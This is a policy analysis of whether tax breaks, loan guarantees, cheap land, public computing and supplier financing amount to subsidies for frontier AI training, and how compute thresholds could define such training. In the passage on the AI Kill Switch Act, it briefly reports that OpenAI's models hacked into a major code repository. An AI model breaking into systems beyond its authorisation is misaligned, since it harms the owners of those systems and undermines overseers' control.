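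If the company instead borrows the $10 billion and a government guarantee cuts its interest rate by two percentage points, it saves $200 million a year for as long as it owes the full amount. If it repays the whole loan at the end of five years, the savings are worth $799 million today at the same 8 per cent discount rate. If it repays a fifth of the loan each year, they are worth $504 million. A guarantee fee of half a percentage point would reduce the first year's saving to $150 million.

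| Support | Benchmark | Value today | Share of chip price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate write-off | Five-year schedule | $260 million | 2.6% |
| Sales-tax exemption | 5.3% tax on the purchase | $530 million | 5.3% |
| Guarantee, loan repaid after five years | Interest two points higher | $799 million | 8.0% |

The two tax measures together are worth 7.9 per cent of the price of the chips, or 6.8 per cent if the sales-tax saving is counted after federal tax. The estimate of a three-week delay assumed support worth 8 per cent of all computing costs, including buildings and power, not just chips. The guarantee is worth more than either tax measure, but it may cost the treasury nothing if the borrower repays, and a budget that records only money spent would show none of this support.

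### Which tax rule is normal

Tax relief has no market price, so its benchmark is the tax that would normally be due. Defenders of data-centre exemptions argue that no tax would be due under a normal sales tax. *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies* (Michel 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that generally available exemptions for business inputs make the tax base more neutral and are not subsidies. Senator Bernie Moreno has proposed taxing away the states' data-centre incentives. In reply, Americans for Tax Reform, a campaign group, asks whether "tax incentive" would include long-standing exemptions for machinery in every industry. It argues that a state can sensibly tax a shovel in the shop, but that also taxing the steel the factory buys to make it would tax the same product twice.

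Suppose a shop sells goods for $100 before tax, and they took $10 worth of servers to produce. A 5.3 per cent tax on the servers adds 53 cents to the cost. If every company in the chain passes that on, the shop charges $100.53 and the customer pays another $5.33 in sales tax. Because of this double taxation, the state collects $5.86 instead of the intended $5.30, and the customer's receipt doesn't show the extra tax separately.

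Walczak provides the most detailed evidence for this side. Of the 45 states with a sales tax, 41 exempt manufacturing machinery by right, but only New York and West Virginia do the same for equipment in all data centres. Most of the others require a data centre to invest a minimum amount or create a minimum number of jobs, and Walczak counts 39 states that treat data centres worse than factories. Texas forgoes $11.5 billion a year in revenue by exempting property used in manufacturing, and hardly anyone objects. Walczak thinks the difference arose because legislators wrote the machinery exemptions with physical goods in mind, and when data centres grew in the late 2000s, states extended the exemption to them as a conditional incentive.

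The argument depends on comparing a data centre with a factory. The data centre looks favoured when compared with a small Virginia firm, which pays tax on its own servers. Americans for Tax Reform says that any business buying a server would get the same exemption, but this is wrong for most states. The group cites *State Taxation of Data Centers* (Walczak, 2025), which notes that the exemption often comes with conditions. The Reason Foundation, which also defends the exemptions, concedes that states have exempted manufacturers' inputs more consistently than those of other businesses.

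The choice of benchmark also explains why the two sides count subsidies differently. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that treats sales-tax exemptions as subsidies, finds that 40 states subsidise data centres. Walczak finds that 38 states either exempt the equipment or have no general sales tax, and calls this ordinary tax treatment.

In 2000, the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, ruled on American tax relief for exporters. The United States argued that it had given up no revenue because no trade rule obliged it to tax the income in question. The judges replied that by this reasoning no government would ever forgo revenue. They held that forgone revenue must be judged against each country's own tax rules. A government may leave a whole category of income untaxed, but if it taxes the category and then exempts part of it, it gives up revenue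 that was otherwise due.

The panel that first heard the case used a "but for" test, under which revenue is "otherwise due" if the company would owe more tax without the measure. The Appellate Body accepted the result but distrusted the test, because a government could evade it by designing a tax system with no general rule for the revenue in question.

Under the "but for" test, whether sales-tax relief counts as a subsidy can depend on how the tax law is written. A state typically taxes all sales of goods and then lists exemptions. Without Virginia's data-centre exemption, servers would be taxable, so the relief is a financial contribution. The same is true of the manufacturers' exemption for factory machinery, so only specificity could distinguish the two. If Virginia instead taxed only purchases by consumers, data centres would pay no more than they do now, but their untaxed purchases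 would not count as a subsidy.

A legislature can avoid some of this trouble by writing the benchmark into the law. For example, the benchmark could be the tax that an ordinary business in the same state pays on the same item. Virginia's exemption would then be a subsidy because small firms pay the tax, but an exemption for every business that buys a server would not. This would be consistent with the principle that Michel defends, while still counting relief that only large data centres can claim as a subsidy.

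The benchmark also affects what people mean by the cost of an exemption. SAN's *Inside the new battleground in the clash over data centers* reports that Ohio's exemption cost $1.6 billion in 2025, compared with an original estimate of $136 million. Walczak replies that the faster-than-expected growth of data centres has not cost Ohio any revenue. That would be right only if none of the data centres would have come to Ohio without the exemption. If the exemption led to 30 per cent of construction, as Justice and Shepherd estimate for Georgia, and the same share of purchases, Ohio gave up about $1.1 billion that it would otherwise have collected.

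### Relief that anyone can claim

One industry can receive most of the money from a tax break that is open to every business. The AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* therefore proposes barring data centres from state and local tax relief, even when the relief is part of a general economic development programme.

Under Article 2.1(c) of the WTO agreement, support that looks general may be specific in practice if few companies use it, if some use it far more than others, if some receive disproportionately large amounts, or if the officials granting it use their discretion to favour certain companies. Whoever applies this test must also consider how diverse the economy is and how long the programme has run.

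Wichita, Kansas, gave property-tax and sales-tax relief to companies that financed construction with a type of city bond. *City of Wichita Industrial Revenue Bonds (IRBs)* (2017) recounts that a WTO panel in a dispute over aid to Boeing found the relief specific under Article 2.1(c), and that the United States appealed. A later panel found that the relief was no longer specific, and the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) defended that finding in its *Appellee Submission of the United States* (2017). According to the Third World Network, an advocacy group, USTR said that when the dispute's last appeal ended in 2019, the only American programme still in breach was a Washington State tax measure worth about $100 million a year. A programme can thus be specific in one period and general in another, which makes it hard for a company to know in advance whether a restriction applies.

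The federal write-off is the most important case for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend at least $720 billion on capital projects in 2026. If half of that went on qualifying equipment, a benefit of 2.6 per cent would be worth more than $9 billion to them, slightly more than the government paid for its stake in Intel. The half is a guess, and there does not seem to be a public figure for the share of the write-off that goes to AI companies.

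Defenders can answer that a dentist who buys an X-ray machine uses the same rule, and that companies that buy more equipment naturally deduct more. A WTO panel would probably agree, because the American economy is so varied. Their case is much weaker in Ohio, where a state authority negotiates how much sales tax to waive and for how long, so even a data centre that meets the minimum requirements may get nothing.

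A government could still deny the write-off to AI companies, but it would then be taxing one industry more heavily than others, and Walczak's complaint about discrimination would apply. People who accept the safety argument may not mind, since they have reasons to tax frontier training anyway. Those who only want the government to stop paying for that training have less reason to support denying the write-off.

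### Land, permits and electricity

Cheap federal land fits the test fairly well. If a lease on one of the US Energy Department's data-centre sites would fetch $20 million a year on the market and the department charges $5 million, the tenant receives a benefit of $15 million a year. The market rent is hard to determine because few private plots come with the same security and power connections, but an open auction would largely solve that problem.

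Faster permits are not a financial contribution unless the government also waives a fee, but they can be worth more than a tax break. If a permit arrives six months sooner and $10 billion of chips would otherwise have stood idle, the company saves about $400 million in financing costs at 8 per cent a year, well above the $260 million from the write-off. But a definition that included every helpful decision by a regulator would be hard to apply. *United States – Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft* (Neven and Sykes, 2014) cites Sykes's earlier argument that nobody can work out the net effect of all a government's taxes and regulations on a company's competitive position. A law could deal with permits separately, by requiring agencies to treat similar projects alike.

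Cheap electricity is harder to classify. A publicly owned utility that sells power too cheaply provides a financial contribution. A private utility does so only if the government directs it to, and a regulator's approval of its prices may not be enough. The WTO test also measures the benefit against the market price, not the cost of supply. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. If serving it costs the grid $10 per megawatt-hour more than it pays, other customers or the utility's owners lose about $88 million a year. Yet if every large factory in the area pays the same rate, there may well be no benefit under the WTO test. To prevent such losses, a legislature would have to require data centres to pay the full cost of the new lines and power stations they need.

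### Public computing and laboratory partnerships

Free time on a public supercomputer is a service provided at less than an adequate price. It is easy to value, since a million chip-hours are worth $2 million to a start-up that would otherwise have paid $2 an hour. The support is specific if the government reserves the time for AI companies, but probably not if scientists in every field can apply and an independent panel chooses among them on merit.

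Article 8 of the WTO agreement once protected aid for up to 75 per cent of the cost of industrial research, or 50 per cent of the cost of early development, ending with a first prototype that could not be used commercially. A footnote also exempted fundamental research that universities conducted independently. Neven and Sykes note that these provisions expired after five years and that WTO members have not renewed them. They could serve as a model for a research exemption in an AI law, but it would be hard for a frontier training run to qualify because a developer can sell access to the finished model almost at once.

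Partnerships with national laboratories are more complicated because both sides contribute. The closest precedent is again the Boeing dispute. NASA and the US Defense Department paid Boeing for research and gave it access to their facilities and sometimes their staff, and Boeing received patent rights. The first panel considered who mainly benefited from the research and concluded that many of the programmes were really transfers of money to Boeing. On appeal, the judges compared the programmes to joint ventures and treated the government's contribution like a purchase of shares. They then compared how public and private research contracts divide patent rights, and found that Boeing had received a benefit.

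Neven and Sykes call this reasoning "woefully deficient", because patents are only one part of the exchange. Suppose a laboratory gives an AI developer $50 million of computing and $10 million of staff time, and lets it keep patents worth $15 million. In return, the developer provides engineers and access to its models. If that contribution is worth $80 million, the developer gives more than the $75 million it receives, so there is no subsidy. If it is worth $40 million, the benefit is $35 million. The result therefore depends heavily on how officials value access to a model, which may have a high list price but cost the developer little to provide.

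The United States also argued that the Defense Department had opened its contracts to competitive bidding. The judges rejected this argument because US law fixed who would own the patents, so companies could not bid on that term. Their reasoning seems weak, because every bidder knew that the winner would keep the patents, and competition should therefore have lowered the contract price by roughly the patents' value.

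### Government purchases of AI

Article 1 includes government purchases of goods but does not mention purchases of services. In the Boeing case, the first panel concluded that purchases of services fell outside the definition, but the Appellate Body left the question open. The omission matters for AI because governments mostly buy access to models and cloud computing. A contract to buy servers at double the market price passes the first part of the test because servers are goods, but a contract to buy access to a chatbot at double the market rate might not.

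The European Union warned that this would leave a large loophole. Neven and Sykes agree, and imagine an agency that pays a domestic company $100 million a day to empty its bins. They suspect that judges would call such a contract a sham and treat the excess as a grant. That might catch extreme cases, but an AI contract at 20 per cent above a fair price would be much harder to expose. A national law could include services. The benefit would then be whatever the government paid above an adequate price, and a contract at a competitive price would not be a subsidy, even if the developer used the profits to train its next model.

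### Who keeps the advantage

After officials identify a benefit, they have to work out who received it. Google trains frontier models in its own data centres, so a tax exemption for those centres benefits it directly. Anthropic rents most of its computing, so an exemption for its supplier's data centres helps Anthropic only if the supplier charges less as a result. Economists use the term "pass-through" for the share of a benefit that reaches the next company in the supply chain.

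In a competitive market, pass-through depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices:

share reaching the buyer = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase the capacity they offer when the price rises by 1 per cent. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases in response to the same rise. If the demand elasticity is 1 and power shortages hold the supply elasticity to 0.5, AI developers receive a third of the benefit of the $530 million sales-tax exemption, or $177 million, and the owners of the computing capacity keep the rest. If suppliers can expand easily and the supply elasticity is 3, developers receive three-quarters, or about $398 million. These elasticities are illustrative, and the formula is only a rough guide because the largest cloud companies have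 market power. Still, in a shortage, a subsidy for data centres may increase their owners' profits more than it supports training.

Government support can also reach a developer through its customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which one developer licenses its model to a company that adapts it for users, and a rival developer enters later. The first developer chooses its fee and how much technical information to share. In one version, the government pays part of the adapting company's cost each time it uses an AI model.

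Without the subsidy, the developer may keep its fee low so that the company gains experience with its model and is less likely to switch to the rival. The subsidy makes a high fee more attractive, and in some conditions the developer raises the fee by more than the subsidy and shares less information. As a hypothetical example, if a $1 subsidy leads the developer to raise its fee from $10 to $11.50, the company pays $10.50 after the subsidy, which is more than before. In other conditions, a small subsidy benefits both developers, the company and its users. The result is theoretical, but it shows how a programme to help hospitals or small firms adopt AI could raise the income of a company that trains frontier models.

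The WTO agreement allows countervailing duties against subsidies that reach a product "directly or indirectly", so aid to a supplier can count. A law restricting support for training could presume that the full subsidy reaches the developer if the recipient belongs to the same corporate group, and require evidence from prices or contracts if it does not. Without the presumption, a developer could place its data centres in a separate company and claim that the subsidy had gone to someone else. The evidence requirement matters because the law could otherwise count every subsidised power station as support for AI training.

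## When support from another company resembles a subsidy

Lawyers separate corporate support from ordinary business with an arm's-length test: would an investor or supplier with no other connection to the developer have offered the same terms? The test is hard to apply to frontier AI because one company is often a developer's shareholder, supplier and guarantor at once, and may accept a poor return on one contract to earn more on another. The calculation therefore has to cover the whole exchange:

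corporate support = market value of what the developer receives − market value of what it gives in return

Both values have to date from the day of signing, as with government purchases of shares.

### Applying the arm's-length test

Whether a cloud discount resembles a subsidy depends heavily on which price it is compared with. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer-protection agency, demanded documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports that staff found some of the developers' discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones. But Google publicly offered about 56 per cent off some AI chips to customers who committed for three years, and the staff did not know what discounts other large buyers had negotiated in private.

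Suppose the list price of a chip-hour is $5, any customer can get it for $2.20 by committing for three years, and a partner pays $1.80. The partner's support is $3.20 an hour measured against the list price, but 40 cents measured against the price open to everyone. If another customer of the same size also pays $1.80, there is no support. Free credits for start-ups usually don't count as support either, because rival clouds offer similar credits to win customers.

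Chipmakers' investments in their own customers are harder to judge. In its report for the quarter ending July 2026, Nvidia (2026) valued its shares in mostly private companies at $47.9 billion, up from $3.8 billion a year earlier. It had promised to invest another $25 billion in AI developers, infrastructure financiers and other private firms. An investment of this kind passes the test if outsiders buy the same shares at the same price. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) describes an easy case, in which Google has the option to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic stock at the public offering price.

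A supplier that negotiates alone can afford to overpay for a customer's shares. Nvidia's main chip business kept 71 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit in that quarter. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a customer that spends it all on extra Nvidia chips, Nvidia earns back roughly $7.1 billion and breaks even if the shares are worth $2.9 billion. An unconnected investor would need them to be worth the full $10 billion. Nvidia has no such advantage if the customer would have bought the chips anyway, or if someone else would have bought them because of a shortage.

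Nvidia also helps customers in less visible ways. It gives some creditworthy buyers up to a year to pay, which at an interest rate of 6 per cent is worth up to about $57 million on a $1 billion order. It has promised to rent computing from smaller cloud companies that buy its chips. They can take the capacity back whenever another customer offers more, but Nvidia remains committed to renting it if nobody does. An ordinary tenant would want a large discount to accept those terms. In some cases Nvidia gets a share of the revenue from other customers, which reduces the value of the support.

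In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed part of OpenAI's rent and power payments at a planned data-centre campus in Ohio, up to a total of $105 billion. According to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026), the guarantees take effect as each of nine buildings opens, starting in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, and Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays its 20-year leases. In exchange, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions.

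At an assumed rate of 1 per cent a year, a bank would charge $1.05 billion a year for this support when the exposure peaks. Instead of paying a fee, OpenAI gives up its choice of chips. If rival chips would have saved it $400 million a year, the support is worth the difference, $650 million a year at the peak. A bank couldn't accept this arrangement in place of a fee because it has no chips to sell. Nvidia does, so the arrangement can be profitable for Nvidia and still be corporate support for OpenAI.

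The guarantees end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating, which suggests that the landlord was unwilling to rely on OpenAI alone. The campus might therefore not be built without them. The safety argument depends on whether it is built, although OpenAI could use the buildings to serve ChatGPT's users as well as to train models.

The test does not work for a company that trains models with its own profits. When Google spends search revenue on Gemini, there is no contract with another company to compare with the market. Officials could ask whether an outside investor would have financed Gemini as a separate business, but they would have to guess. The test does apply if Google uses $1 billion of the same revenue to buy shares in Anthropic.

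A restriction on corporate support would therefore favour developers with a rich parent company. It might also move spending rather than reduce it. FTC staff found that executives at one cloud company agreed it made no sense to pay for generative AI twice, once through a partner and once in house. Without the partner, that company would have had more reason to train its own models.

### A circular deal, step by step

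In circular financing, a supplier gives money to a customer, which spends it on the supplier's products. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

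Microsoft and Nvidia first buy shares in Anthropic, which they record as an asset. Anthropic receives cash, which is not revenue. Microsoft then equips its data centres, largely with Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia books revenue when it delivers them. Anthropic pays Microsoft as it uses the computing, and Microsoft books cloud revenue. If Anthropic's value rises, its investors can also report a gain on their shares. Nvidia's gains on all its shareholdings came to $23.7 billion in the six months to July 2026, about a sixth of its pre-tax profit.

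If Anthropic failed after paying Microsoft $12 billion, Microsoft would lose its $5 billion stake and have $18 billion of capacity left to rent out. If it could get only half the agreed price, it would lose another $9 billion in revenue. Nvidia would lose its $10 billion stake but keep what Microsoft paid for the chips. Anthropic's other shareholders would also lose their money. One cloud company told the FTC that its risk was limited because it could resell the capacity or use it internally. That reasoning holds up if a single developer fails, but less so if demand for AI falls everywhere.

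The two investors' $15 billion would cover at most half of Anthropic's $30 billion bill, so the rest has to come from customers and other investors. The amounts in such announcements are also often maximums. Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was still unsigned in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

The older partnerships were more circular. The table compares how much Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic with how much Anthropic had promised to spend with them. The figures come from public data collected by FTC staff and from Anthropic's prospectus.

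| Investor and date | Invested | Promised spending | Invested per dollar promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first investment | $4 billion | At least $4 billion | Up to $1.00 |
| Amazon, 2026 | $18 billion | $110 billion | $0.16 |
| Google, January 2025 | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | Up to $0.85 |
| Google, 2026 | $23 billion | $114.5 billion | $0.20 |

Amazon and Google have conditionally promised another $15 billion and $20 billion respectively, which would raise the 2026 ratios to 30 and 38 cents. Anthropic would still have to get most of the money elsewhere, which weakens the charge that the suppliers are simply buying their own products. Anthropic also now owes far more than its suppliers have given it, and must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

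*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues more harshly that the pressure to save on computing "disappears entirely" when investor and supplier are the same company, because high spending brings the supplier revenue and justifies the developer's next valuation. Documents that several companies gave the FTC offer some support, suggesting that the companies saw their investments and cloud contracts as connected, although one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled the two. But "entirely" is too strong, because Anthropic also has shareholders who earn nothing from its cloud bills. It sold $81.3 billion of shares to such buyers when it listed in November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026).

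### What existing law would have to prove

Predatory-pricing law deals with prices that are too low, but its conditions are strict. Since the Supreme Court's Brooke Group decision of 1993, an American claimant has had to prove that a company charged less than its costs and was likely to recover its losses later by raising prices. European Union law does not require proof of recovery, but it applies only if the company dominates its market. If a chip-hour costs the cloud company $1.20 to supply, the partner's price of $1.80 is lawful, however far below the list price. At $1, the company would lose $200 million on a billion chip-hours, but an American claimant would still have to explain how the company could raise prices later while competing with two other giant clouds. The law also fits guarantees and share purchases poorly, because they may not involve a low price.

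Merger control covers purchases of shares, including minority stakes. To challenge a purchase under section 7 of the Clayton Act, the US government must show that the purchase may substantially lessen competition in some market. The law exempts shares that a company holds solely as an investment, and the duty to notify the authorities in advance generally applies to voting shares. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock in Anthropic, a structure that has historically kept such deals out of formal merger review, according to Newsquawk's market-news item *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026).

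Investors can have influence without voting rights. FTC staff found that at least one partnership gave the cloud company a right to be consulted, and that one developer could not release a model on its own service until the model was available on the partner's cloud. An authority could use such terms as evidence of control. But if it won the case, it would normally block or undo the share purchase, and the cheap computing could continue under a separate contract.

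Transfer-pricing rules come closest to the arm's-length test. They stop a corporate group from shifting profits to a low-tax country through artificial internal prices. The tax authority must show that the same interests control both companies and that the price differs from what unrelated companies would have agreed. Amazon's non-voting stake of about 11 per cent is unlikely to amount to control. The rules do apply when one Google subsidiary charges another for computing, but a violation only changes where Google pays tax. The rules' methods for finding a comparable price would still help a legislature that wanted to restrict corporate support.

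Accountants already have to make a similar judgement. Under US rules, a supplier that pays a customer must deduct the payment from its revenue unless it receives something distinct in return. If it does, it must still deduct anything it paid above fair value. For example, if Nvidia paid a customer $10 billion for shares worth $8 billion, it should deduct $2 billion from its revenue. To punish a company for getting this wrong, a regulator would normally have to show that the error was large enough to matter to investors.

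Outsiders can rarely check whether a company's support resembles a subsidy. Cape Fear Advisors found that Google's and Amazon's filings included their computing deals with Anthropic, its two largest, only within larger totals. A smaller deal with SpaceX appeared by name, at $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic's prospectus later disclosed much of the missing detail, but OpenAI has not listed its shares and has published nothing comparable.

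### The AI Bubble Transparency Act

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026) on 10 June, and the Senate sent it to the Banking Committee. The bill would only require disclosure and would not forbid loans, guarantees or circular deals.

The bill would give the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, 180 days to order financial companies to report their loans to AI-related businesses and their shareholdings in them. The order would cover investments in chipmakers, data centres, cloud companies and model developers. For each loan, the lender would report the amount, borrower, interest rate, length and collateral, along with the borrower's total debts, including off-balance-sheet debts. The office could exempt banks with less than $10 billion in assets and companies with less than $500 million at stake.

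Within a year of the bill becoming law, a council of financial regulators would publish a report on the risks, and the office would give the raw data to two congressional committees. In January, Warren had asked the Treasury for a similar investigation, but the Treasury did not confirm that it would conduct one, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream* (2026), a press release from the bill's sponsors.

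The interest rates could be the most useful part for measuring corporate support. If a lender charges 6 per cent on a loan that Nvidia has guaranteed and 8 per cent on a similar loan without a guarantee, the gap is a market estimate of the guarantee's value. But only financial companies would have to report, so Nvidia would not have to disclose its guarantees, nor Microsoft its discounts. The list of loan details also omits guarantees, although the office could ask lenders for any other information it needs. To track corporate support, a legislature would have to extend the reporting duty to suppliers and require both sides of a linked deal to appear in the same report.

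### Whose money is at risk

If OpenAI stops paying its rent in Ohio, Nvidia's shareholders lose money, but taxpayers don't necessarily. This is a serious objection to restricting corporate support. Investors choose these risks and can sell their shares if they dislike them. Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers, often because they understand the business better than a bank and can find another use for the equipment if a customer fails. A discount that no unrelated company would offer may be generous or foolish, but neither is normally a reason for the law to intervene.

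The investments have also paid off so far. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $159 billion at the listing price, several times what Amazon had put in. Without suppliers' money, Anthropic and OpenAI might have struggled to compete with Google, so a ban could have produced the concentration that critics of subsidies fear. The waste argument is also weak here, since no public money is involved.

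If frontier training endangers outsiders, the danger is the same whether suppliers fund it or Anthropic finances it from subscriptions. That danger would be a reason to limit training itself, but it gives no special reason to restrict money from suppliers.

One reply, based on market power, is that suppliers use their support to bind developers and shut out rivals. Hindustan Times reports that cloud companies handled 48 per cent of Anthropic's sales in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. These companies also see Anthropic's prices while selling models of their own, and Anthropic says that moving its work elsewhere would be "costly" and "time-consuming". In 2025, Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of the sales they handled, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

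Yet Anthropic buys computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so it is hardly a captive customer. The Ohio campus is a better example, because Nvidia's guarantee keeps most rival AI chips out of 4.25 gigawatts of data centres. US antitrust law can apply to such exclusive contracts if they close a substantial part of a market to competitors, but one campus may be too small for that. Even if the market-power argument succeeds, it supports banning only the exclusivity clause. OpenAI could then keep the guarantee and choose its own chips, although Nvidia would probably want a fee.

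Hidden leverage is a stronger reason for public concern, because losses can spread to people who never invested in AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the credit-rating agency Moody's had found about $662 billion of future data-centre leases that were not yet on the largest technology companies' balance sheets. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a January 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on the industry's shift from paying with cash flow to borrowing. The paper also states that most frontier developers have a ratio of debt to income that few other industries would tolerate. A letter to the Treasury secretary published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) warned that AI companies unable to service their debts could cause losses across connected financial institutions.

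Nvidia could probably absorb the Ohio guarantee today, since $105 billion is about five months of its operating profit at the mid-2026 rate. By November, the company had made no payments on any of its guarantees, which then totaled $118 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. But OpenAI would be most likely to default during a slump in demand for AI, when Nvidia's own profits would also be falling.

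Developers face the same problem through their suppliers. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), Anthropic has warned that some of its suppliers depend on outside credit support, and that contracted capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive if they lost it. These risks justify disclosure, and perhaps limits on how much banks may lend against AI guarantees. A general ban on suppliers investing in customers would be unjustified, since buying shares with cash adds no debt.

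Private financing is also partly public if lenders expect a government rescue. They will charge less interest, and taxpayers will bear part of the risk without receiving a fee. A draft resolution in the U.S. House of Representatives opposes such a rescue. The interest rates reported under the Warren–Blumenthal bill might show some of the effect of an expected rescue, but regulators would have to separate it from the effect of Nvidia's own promise to pay.

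## What counts as frontier AI training

To apply a restriction, officials need to know whether a company trains frontier models, as well as how much support it received. Legislators have written several definitions that could help, based on the number of operations in a training run, the price of its computing or the size of the building that holds the chips. A legislature could also name companies or test their finished models. Most of these definitions come from laws and bills about safety, water or electricity, so legislators did not choose the thresholds with subsidies in mind.

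### Counting operations

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes large developers publish safety plans, uses 10^26 to define a frontier model. Belfield explains that lawmakers are concerned with capability but measure compute because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Compute also suits subsidy law, because a developer plans the size of a run in advance and can declare it when applying for support.

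The computing for a training run costs about $14 million at the lower threshold of 10^25 operations and about $139 million at the higher threshold of 10^26, assuming chips that peak at 10^15 operations a second, run at 40 per cent of that speed and cost $2 an hour. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The lower threshold would therefore deny support to a start-up that was just trying to match a three-year-old model. A law that counted only operations could also cover a very large weather-forecasting model. The EU avoids this by applying its rules only to general-purpose models.

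The higher threshold misses part of the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Anthropic had backed California's figure as a starting point, but since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the recommendation more credible. The recommendation also seems better than either threshold alone, because its size condition would spare start-ups.

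### What to add up

A compute threshold means little unless the law specifies which operations count. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. This closes an obvious gap but creates a problem for anyone who adapts another organisation's model. If a university uses 10^22 operations to adapt a downloadable model that took 10^26 to train, and the law adds the two figures, the university would count as having trained a frontier model.

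The European Commission's guidelines address this by treating a developer that adapts a model as the provider of a new one only if it uses more than about a third of the original model's training compute. This exempts the university, but it could also exempt a company that used 3 × 10^25 operations to improve the same model, which is more than it took to train GPT-4. A subsidy law would do better to count the compute that the recipient and its affiliates used themselves.

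Synthetic data, which is text or code that one model writes to train another, can use more compute than the training run it feeds. Two rules of thumb give the scale. Generating data takes about 2 operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the model) for each token, a fragment of text, and training takes about 6. Suppose a model with 10^12 parameters writes 5 × 10^12 tokens, and the developer uses them to train a smaller model with 10^11 parameters:

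generating the data = 2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12 = 10^25 operations

training the smaller model = 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^24 operations

The smaller model's own training is well below the EU's threshold, but the total of 1.3 × 10^25 is above it. The EU AI Act's introductory text says the total should include synthetic data generation.

A law that covered only released models would also leave out those that developers keep for internal use. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites a 2024 report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and used it internally to generate data and judge answers for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of releasing it. Unreleased models are still common. Anthropic has disclosed three from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

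Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, is harder to cover when the stronger model belongs to a rival. The developer buys the answers through an ordinary account and its own compute stays low, so a compute threshold may well miss it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Distillation accounts for only part of the difference, because followers also copy proven methods and train on similar data. This gap in coverage weakens the safety argument less than it seems to, because a follower has less to copy if the leader slows down.

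### Pricing the computing

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets its thresholds in dollars instead of computing operations. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, after OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked into a major code repository, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their models and does not concern subsidies. It covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US cloud price. The company must also offer the system to others and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

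The market price of computing is a good measure of training cost for a subsidy law. Suppose a run needs $120 million of computing at market rates and public support pays a quarter of the bill. If the threshold were based on the developer's actual spending of $90 million, the subsidy itself would take the run below it. The market price also works for Google, which trains on its own chips and pays no rent.

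However, the number of operations that $100 million buys depends on the price of chip time. With the chip speed and utilisation assumed above, it buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations at $2 per chip-hour, 1.4 × 10^26 at $1 and 4.8 × 10^25 at $3. A run of 10^26 operations would be covered at the current price but not if the price halved. The bill also refers to a system "developed utilizing" the computing but does not specify whether failed experiments count. If they do, a model whose final run cost $20 million could be covered.

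The revenue test would work badly for subsidies. An interviewee told TechTarget that few companies would reach $500 million in revenue, which is reassuring for ordinary businesses that use AI. But a new developer with billions from investors and no product would not reach it either, and that kind of company might do a training run only with a public guarantee. The test can also cover a software company that trains no models but sells a popular product built on someone else's. The bill exempts anyone who provides a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, so a non-profit laboratory could train the largest model in the world and keep its subsidies.

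### Measuring the building

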